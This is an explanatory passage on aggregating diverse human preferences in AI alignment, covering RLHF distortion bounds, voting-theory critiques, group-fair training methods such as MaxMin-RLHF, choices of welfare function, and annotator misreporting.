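Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. A distortion of 2 means the method always achieves at least half of the best achievable average. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, and that the number of comparisons grows without limit. The table gives their results for large β.

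| Method | Free to move from the reference model | Required to stay near it |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At least about β, at most a multiple of β² | Grows at least exponentially with β |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Any method with one comparison per person | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |

Nash learning from human feedback doesn't use a reward model. It trains the AI towards a mix of answers that would win at least half of human comparisons, on average, against the mix from any other version of the AI. If a majority prefers one answer to each of the others, as with A above, the method always gives that answer. If the majority preferences form a symmetrical cycle, it gives each answer equally often. The name refers to the Nash equilibrium of the contest between versions, not to Nash welfare.

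The limit in the last row applies to any method, because different populations can produce the same comparisons. It equals (β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β), which is 1.08 at β = 1 and 2.53 at β = 5. At β = 5, no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best average utility.

The right-hand column compares each method with the best AI that stays equally close to the reference model. Nash learning keeps its guarantee, but RLHF does much worse. Only the top-scoring answer matters when RLHF has no limit on how far it can move from the reference model, but staying close requires it to spread probability over several answers. The sizes of the gaps between rewards then matter too, and they need not match differences in average utility. If the two answers in each comparison are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion can be arbitrarily large even for a fixed β.

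These are worst cases, so they don't show how much welfare people lose with a typical chatbot. Nash learning also doesn't recover the missing information about how strongly people hold their preferences. If people pick what they prefer in the 51-to-49 example, it picks the option the 51 prefer in both cases.

A model can also do well on average while serving one group badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the optimal guarantee to every group on a list fixed in advance, even if the groups overlap. The method still uses one comparison per person, but it lets the AI answer differently depending on the user's groups. It trains only one model, whereas training a separate model for every combination of 20 overlapping groups could take more than a million. The data it needs grow only with the logarithm of the number of groups,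 though small groups require more.

Brodkey and colleagues tested this on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. Average distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. A group's distortion approaches 1 when almost everyone in it shares a favourite that the AI is free to give them. Much of the gain comes from being able to give different people different answers, so the method helps less when everyone must share one decision.

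### When everyone agrees

If each answer's score can be set independently, RLHF scores one answer above another whenever everyone prefers it. When everyone prefers y to z, anyone who prefers z to a third answer also prefers y to that answer, so y has the higher Borda score. But a real reward model also has to score answers that weren't in its training data. It computes scores from features, so changing the weight on one feature changes many scores at once.

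*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model that takes a weighted sum of features can rank an answer below one that everyone likes less. This can happen when the model is fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula or with a broad class of other methods. The paper's counterexample uses two features, which we can call detail and politeness. Three answers have detail levels of 3, 2 and 1 and politeness levels of 2, 2 and 1. The majority values both features equally and ranks the answers in that order. The minority wants less detail, doesn't care about politeness, and ranks them in reverse.

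The same majority supports each step in the ranking, so the best fit spaces the three scores equally. The first two answers differ only in detail, while the second and third differ in both features, so equal spacing is possible only if politeness has no weight. Now suppose we add a near-copy of each answer, which hardly changes the fit. The copy of the third answer is slightly less detailed than the original and more polite by twice that amount. Both groups prefer this copy to the original, but the reward model ranks it lower because it is less detailed.

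Large groups rarely agree unanimously, so this result has limited practical importance. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) describe a more realistic case in which the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. An answer that is better on all three could still get a lower reward. They prove that this failure can still occur with polynomial reward models of any fixed degree and with small neural networks. Neither result shows how often large reward models make this mistake.

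Researchers have proposed three kinds of repair:

- Ge and colleagues replace the usual fitting with a version of the Copeland rule. It fills the ranking from the top, and considers only orders that a weighted sum can produce and that respect unanimous preferences. It assumes that a weighted sum can also represent each person's own ranking.
- Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual fitting and change the data. If comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly, and the two answers always differ by the same distance, a weighted-sum model respects unanimity even for pairs outside the data. Real data are not so regular, but developers could rescale and reweight them to come closer.
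- Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, add a separate correction to each answer's score. They compute the smallest total correction that satisfies every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as their way of breaking cycles allows.

These corrections exist only for answers in the training data, so a reward model has to score new answers without them. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore also fit the feature weights to reduce the violations that remain without the corrections. On a real dataset that recorded each person's choices, this produced 16% fewer violations than the Bradley–Terry fit but did not eliminate them.

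### Does Arrow's theorem make alignment to everyone impossible?

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) cites Arrow's theorem and a separate theorem by Sen to argue that RLHF cannot align an AI with everyone. But Arrow's theorem only shows that a rule based on rankings must give up at least one of his conditions. When each response's score can be set freely, RLHF follows the Borda rule, which gives up only independence of irrelevant alternatives.

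The usual response to Arrow's theorem is to weaken its independence condition. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues conclude from the literature after Arrow that this is necessary to avoid dictators and vetoes. In RLHF, the ranking of two answers then depends partly on which other answers are in the pool, which the developer controls. Many voting rules remain, and they can disagree. In one of the paper's examples, with 23 voters and three options, three well-known rules each pick a different winner. This supports Mishra's proposal that developers should disclose their voting rule, but not his claim of impossibility. Arrow's theorem also doesn't apply to methods that collect utilities that can be compared across people.

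Sen's theorem says that no rule can always follow unanimous preferences and also give at least two people the final say over a personal matter of their own. The conflict arises when people have preferences about each other's personal matters. The theorem shows only that some combinations of preferences cause a conflict, so it doesn't support Mishra's inference that any AI trained by RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some way. An assistant can also let each user decide what kind of language to avoid. That may override a unanimous preference about what other people should see, but many people would accept this. Mishra's own recommendation to build models for particular groups of users also moves toward letting users decide for themselves.

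### What richer feedback can reveal

Aouad and colleagues try to recover average utility from ordinary comparisons by changing how the reward model is fitted. Their sign estimator picks the scores that agree with as many individual choices as possible, regardless of how large the gaps between scores are. If people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, the majority prefers whichever answer has the higher average utility, so the ranking is correct. In a simulation with AI personas modelled on real people, the method reduced disagreement with the population's true average preferences from 12% to 8%. But the symmetry assumption fails when a minority has much more at stake than the majority, and the sign estimator would still choose the answer that lowers utility by 10 for each person in a 30% minority.

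Welfare functions that are sensitive to inequality depend on how utilities are spread across people, which one comparison per person can't show. For example, suppose that in one population half the people want formal answers, half want casual ones, and nobody cares about length. In a second population, half want long answers, half want short ones, and nobody cares about formality. If each person chooses between a long formal answer and a short casual one, both populations split 50–50. They would also split 50–50 if the choice were instead between a short formal answer and a long casual one. A developer who wants to avoid very unhappy users should choose medium formality for the first population and medium length for the second, but the data don't show which population is which.

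Asking each person both questions solves the problem. People in the first population choose the formal answer twice or the casual answer twice, while people in the second choose the long answer twice or the short answer twice. The developer only has to record which choices came from the same person. Preference datasets often omit this information.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*. One comparison per person is enough to find the answer with the highest average utility, but not to learn how much utilities vary. With enough people, two comparisons per person reveal the whole distribution of preferences, so a developer could estimate any welfare function that depends on it. One graded comparison per person, in which people report whether their preference is stronger than some threshold, also works.

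The theorem assumes that utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features and that developers can ask about every combination of feature differences. It also assumes that everyone's list of weights has the same overall length. This explains why one comparison can identify the best average here, although Gölz and colleagues prove that it can't in general. Equal length means that nobody cares more than anyone else overall, which rules out a minority with much stronger preferences on every issue. The developer makes this interpersonal comparison before collecting any data, just as they would by setting everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. Asking people to choose between more pairs of answers can't show whether it is right.

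## Choosing a welfare function and training an AI system towards it

A developer can choose a welfare function openly and train a system to score well on it, instead of leaving the aggregation rule to the fitting procedure. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment, in which an AI system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it takes into account the welfare of everyone it affects. A recommendation system that keeps users engaged but makes politics more polarised can be directly aligned without being socially aligned. Their benchmark, "ideal social alignment", uses the social welfare function from welfare economics. They think nobody can reach it in practice, and expect real systems to work from a partial ranking of the options.

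Even an approximation requires five decisions:

- Whose utilities count? Paid annotators may differ from users, and both may differ from other people the system affects. The developer can also count groups instead of individuals.
- How does the developer estimate the utilities?
- How does the developer put them on one scale?
- Which function combines them?
- How does the system learn from the result?

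### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies maximin to groups of people with similar preferences. The developer needs to know which comparisons came from the same person, but not who belongs to which group.

1. Choose a number of groups and start with a reward model for each.
2. Assign each person to the reward model that gives their choices the highest probability.
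3. Refit each reward model to the choices of the people assigned to it. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.
4. Let the AI produce answers and calculate each group's average reward.
5. Update the AI to raise the reward of the group with the lowest average, with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. Repeat steps 4 and 5.

The lowest group can change from one update to the next. A group's size doesn't matter, so a group of ten people counts as much as a group of a thousand.

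In a small experiment with GPT-2, 80% of simulated annotators preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive and short ones. These preferences were easy to reconcile because a review can be both positive and short.

A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open language model, and had GPT-4 play annotators from two groups with different tastes. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was ten times larger, the figures were 72% and 42%, so the model did worse than guessing on the smaller group's choices. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained AI's answers to the original model's, averaged over three pairs of groups.

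| Training | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, equal groups | 55% | 53% |
| One reward model, A six times larger | 55% | 48% |
| One reward model, A ten times larger | 55% | 45% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57% | 57% |

Group B does 12 points better under MaxMin-RLHF than in the row above it, but most of that difference comes from the skewed data. Chakraborty and colleagues fitted the group reward models to equal numbers of users from each group, so the fairest comparison is with the first row. The gain over that row is about 4 points, which is too small to be reliable with 50 test prompts per pair.

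### When the worst-off group is small

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found in *SharedRep-RLHF* that MaxMin-RLHF served the minority worse as its share of the data shrank. In the film-review task, the minority approached parity with the majority only when its share reached about 20%. MaxMin-RLHF trains the AI on the worst-off group's reward model, and a small group supplies little data for fitting that model.

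Another approach keeps the maximin objective but fits the groups' reward models together instead of separately. A shared layer learns a few traits, such as brevity or correctness, from everyone's comparisons. Each group's data is then needed only to estimate how much weight that group gives each trait.

They tested this on film reviews and school maths problems. For the reviews, the majority wanted short ones, while the minority mainly wanted positive ones and cared somewhat about brevity. For the maths problems, the majority mainly wanted brief solutions and the minority wanted step-by-step explanations, though both groups cared somewhat about correctness. The table gives the minority's average score.

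| Minority share | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Maths: MaxMin | Maths: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | **0.687** | 0.239 | **0.310** |
| 5% | 0.628 | **0.690** | 0.137 | **0.288** |
| 10% | 0.647 | **0.706** | 0.194 | **0.293** |
| 15% | – | – | **0.317** | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | **0.725** | **0.296** | 0.270 |

Sharing data helped most when the minority was very small, but in the maths task separate reward models did better once the minority reached 15%. Both methods scored lower than an AI trained on the true preferences, which scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on maths. The tasks also suited the new method, because the groups were designed to share a trait.

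Developers can also collect more data from the people they represent worst. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI to predict most of people's choices and a welfare function to decide where to spend a limited budget for human labels. Each person's utility runs from 0 to 1 and measures how accurately the training labels represent their preferences. The function is a weighted power sum, so developers can prioritize people with inaccurate labels, a chosen group, or both. In training tests with synthetic preferences, using human labels for 20% of comparisons closed 75–86% of the gap in predicting preferences between training on AI labels alone and training on true labels alone. The common scale is easy to justify here because it measures accuracy, but accurate labels don't guarantee that the AI will treat someone well.

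### Putting fitted rewards on one scale

A reward model fitted to comparisons captures only the differences in reward between answers. Adding 1 to all of a group's rewards doesn't change any predicted choice, but it can change which group looks worst off.

Suppose group A's rewards are 2 for answer x and 0 for answer y, while group B's are 0 for x and 1 for y. Ignoring the penalty for moving away from the reference model, maximin gives x one-third of the time, so each group's average reward is two-thirds. Adding the same amount to both of B's rewards wouldn't change B's comparisons, but it would change how often maximin gives x. If both rewards rise by 1, maximin gives x two-thirds of the time, and if they rise by 2, it always gives x.

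MaxMin-RLHF compares the groups' fitted rewards directly, so the arbitrary constant in each group's reward can determine which group it helps. Measuring each group's gain over the reference model's answers would cancel these constants. But this treats the reference model as an equally good starting point for everyone, so a group that the reference model already serves badly gets no extra priority. Setting each group's worst answer at 0 and its best at 1 also removes the constants, but assumes that the difference between the best and worst answers matters equally to every group.

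A sum of utilities depends on the units used for each person's utility. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people who choose consistently get larger fitted utilities than people who choose erratically, so they have more influence on the sum. This makes sense if consistency reflects strong preferences, but not if it only reflects patience with the labelling task.

### Welfare as a linear problem

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that the optimisation is much simpler under the common assumption that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features and that the AI chooses between two options at a time.

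Suppose an AI distributes donated food and faces two equally common decisions. In the first, one recipient is 2 units needier than the other but 2 units farther away. In the second, the recipients are equally far away and one is 2 units needier. Ann gives need a weight of 4 and nearness a weight of 1. Bob gives need a weight of 1 and nearness a weight of 3.

The AI's impact is a list with one number per feature. It is the average over all decisions of (p − ½) × (features of the first option − features of the second), where p is the probability that the AI chooses the first option. An AI that always chooses the needier recipient has an impact of 1 on need and −½ on nearness. Relative to choosing at random, it changes Ann's welfare by 4 × 1 + 1 × (−½) = 3.5 and Bob's by 1 × 1 + 3 × (−½) = −0.5.

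Everyone agrees about the second decision, so only the first one matters for choosing a rule:

| Objective | Chooses the needier, farther recipient | Ann | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 100% | 3.5 | −0.5 | **3** |
| Largest total with nobody below 0 | 75% | 2.75 | 0 | 2.75 |
| Maximin | 20% | 1.1 | **1.1** | 2.2 |

Welfare is a complicated function of an AI's parameters, but it is a linear function of impact. The possible impacts form a convex shape with flat sides, in this example a parallelogram. Total welfare is highest at the point of the shape farthest in the direction of people's average weights, which standard linear optimisation methods can find. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that each impact inside the shape results from some setting of the AI's parameters. The AI can get arbitrarily close to impacts on the edge, though this may require very large parameters.

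A minimum level of welfare for each person is also a linear condition. It works like giving extra weight to the people it protects. In the example, the floor of 0 has the same effect as counting Bob's utility 1.5 times. This makes the two recipients in the first decision tied, so the AI can mix between them.

The researchers applied this to people's choices about kidney allocation, food distribution, trolley problems and language model responses. They fitted each person's weights and calculated what different rules would do, but did not train a language model on the results. In the language model data, from 2,387 annotators, both the largest-total rule and RLHF left some people worse off than random choice would. Welfare floors prevented this, but average welfare fell more as the floors rose. Most of that drop came from a small number of people whose floors were hard to meet.

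In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about what mattered but differed in how strongly they cared. In the trolley and language model data, they wanted different things, so the choice of rule matters more there.

The guarantees are exact only if the features stay fixed and capture everything people care about, and the developer knows which decisions the AI will face. Language model training usually changes the features, so for a real chatbot the result is an approximation of unknown quality.

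### Which function do people prefer?

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked people in the US to choose the "best compromise" between health proposals affecting three equal groups. One question offered these reductions in the cost of a medical visit:

| Proposal | Savings in dollars | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51, 1, 1 | 53 | 51 |
| 2 | 1, 101, 101 | **203** | 10,201 |
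| 3 | 51, 51, 51 | 153 | **132,651** |

When the proposal with the highest sum differed from the one with the highest product, participants who saw only numbers chose the highest-product proposal in 116 of 216 responses and the highest-sum proposal in 37. With charts, the highest-product proposal received 145 to 165 responses and the highest-sum proposal 24 to 38. One chart was designed to make the sum easy to see, so the pattern doesn't depend on a display that favoured the product. Participants also preferred the highest-product proposals to those selected by maximin or by a sum with a penalty for inequality.

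This is good evidence that people dislike very unequal compromises, but weaker evidence against adding utilities. The numbers described dollars, minutes, days and years of life, which are not utilities. If each further dollar matters less to someone who has already saved many, a utilitarian could also choose the third proposal. If utility is logarithmic, adding utilities always favors the same proposal as multiplying the original numbers. The phrase "best compromise" may also have encouraged people to look for something every group could accept.

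### What language models do

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested how 20 language models from the 2025 generation, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, distributed tasks among 12 smaller models. Each task represented a work opportunity. The benchmark measured fairness by how evenly the allocator shared out the tasks, and efficiency by correct answers relative to cost. The overall score was the product of the two.

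The results poorly fit Shi and colleagues' conclusion that most of the models were strongly utilitarian, meaning that they favoured efficiency over equal shares. A simple rule that gave tasks to the recipients with the best record reached an efficiency of 122, while no language model exceeded 70. Random allocation was fairer than every model and scored higher overall than 15 of the 20. Many models created inequality without gaining much efficiency, partly because some of the strongest ones relied on the recipients' initial ratings instead of their results.

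Their behaviour also changed easily. When DeepSeek-V3 had to explain its choice in one sentence, its fairness score fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Threatening the models with penalties for inequality raised fairness by 0.08 on average. A developer who wants a particular welfare function therefore can't assume that a model will apply it by default.

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested later models, including Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2, as players in 1,535 two-player games about risks such as arms races. On average, the models chose the action that led to the largest total payoff 61% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus did so 87% of the time, GPT-5.2 63% and Grok 4.1 Fast 35%. These figures don't show which welfare function the models favoured, because the same outcomes were best under the sum, maximin and Nash welfare in 90% of the games.

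All the disagreements came from Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to back down. Suppose each player gets 3 if both back down, but if only one does, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. The sum is 6 either way, but maximin and Nash welfare rank the equal outcome higher. The games were symmetric, so neither player started out worse off or belonged to a permanent minority. The three functions can therefore give the same answer in these games but different answers about how a chatbot should treat a small group of users. When Moore and colleagues generated proposals with random benefits for three groups, the sum and the product gave different answers 17% of the time.

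### Are preferences the right input?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to using preferences as the basis for alignment. People often form preferences on the spot from reasons and values, and some of those values may have no common measure. Preferences also change over time and between contexts. Annotators may not even report what they want. Someone who marks the more helpful of two answers is judging helpfulness, not which answer would be better overall, so adding up such judgements may not measure anyone's welfare.

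"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that AI systems follow norms suited to their roles, such as the role of a good assistant, and that the people affected negotiate these norms. Different systems could then follow different norms, instead of one system trying to satisfy everyone's preferences as fully as possible.

A defender of welfare functions can accept much of this objection. A welfare function can use measures of health or well-being instead of preferences, and people who disagree about norms still need some way to choose among them. But agreeing on how a medical assistant should handle private information is much easier than agreeing on a ranking of every possible outcome. For systems with narrow roles, the objection is a good reason not to build a complete welfare function.

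The philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argued in 2025 that alignment should mean treating people's claims fairly, under principles that come from a fair process. On this view, high total welfare does not by itself justify a decision to the people who lose from it. Welfare floors partly answer this concern by limiting how much anyone can lose, but they don't cover claims about how a decision is made, such as a right to keep a promised place in a queue. People could still use a fair process to choose a welfare function for some decisions, such as how to distribute food, but the function's authority would then come from the process.

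Peter Eckersley raised a different problem in 2018, based on impossibility theorems about populations of different sizes. Ranking populations by total welfare implies that enough lives barely worth living are better than ten billion excellent ones. Ranking them by average welfare implies that adding someone with a good life can make things worse if everyone else has a better one. The theorems show that every complete ranking violates some condition that most people find compelling. This problem matters little for a chatbot that serves a fixed group of users, but a system that influences how many people will exist can't avoid it. Eckersley concluded that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should have uncertain objectives, such as a partial ranking or a set of rankings with probabilities. Such a system still needs a rule for options it can't rank, such as leaving the choice to people.

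### False reports and fragile estimates

An explicit welfare function gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. In the food example, maximising total welfare leaves Bob with a welfare of −0.5. If he doubles his reported weights, the AI chooses the nearer recipient in the first decision, which raises his true welfare to 1.5 and lowers Ann's to 0.5. Rescaling everyone's weight vector to the same length stops simple exaggeration, but Bob can get the same result by claiming to care only about nearness.

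Wojtowicz and colleagues describe rules under which nobody can gain by lying. For example, the AI can handle each decision as a randomly chosen person would. In the food example, Ann then gets 2 and Bob gets 0.5, for a total of 2.5 instead of 3. A single AI can reproduce these results on average. The rule works because it ignores how strongly people feel. This also means it can lose almost all the achievable welfare when a few people have much more at stake than the rest. The losses were limited in all four datasets they studied.

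Under their assumptions, ordinary RLHF has the same protection when annotators are completely consistent and the AI varies its answers as much as the annotators' choices vary. If the AI always gives the highest-reward answer, people can gain by ranking a rival answer last, as under the Borda rule.

Even when everyone is honest, maximin and Nash welfare can depend heavily on one estimate. Under maximin, an error that makes one group look worst off can redirect all the training towards it. Splitting one group in two can also reveal a new worst-off group, or make one appear worst off because of noise. When Mukherjee and colleagues' measure of the gap between groups halves, their bound on how much data is enough to find the worst-off group grows about sixteenfold.

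Nash welfare is sensitive to each group's zero point. In the medical-cost example, the product is much higher for equal savings of 51 dollars. But if the first group's zero point were 17 dollars lower, its savings would count as 18 under the second proposal and 68 under the third. The products would then be 183,618 and 176,868, so the unequal second proposal would score higher.

Adding utilities avoids this problem, but errors can still affect the result, as Bob's exaggeration shows. A developer can test any of these functions by varying each group's estimates within their margin of error and checking whether the trained AI would change. If it would change, a milder prioritarian function can still favour the worst-off group without making the outcome depend on one uncertain number alone.
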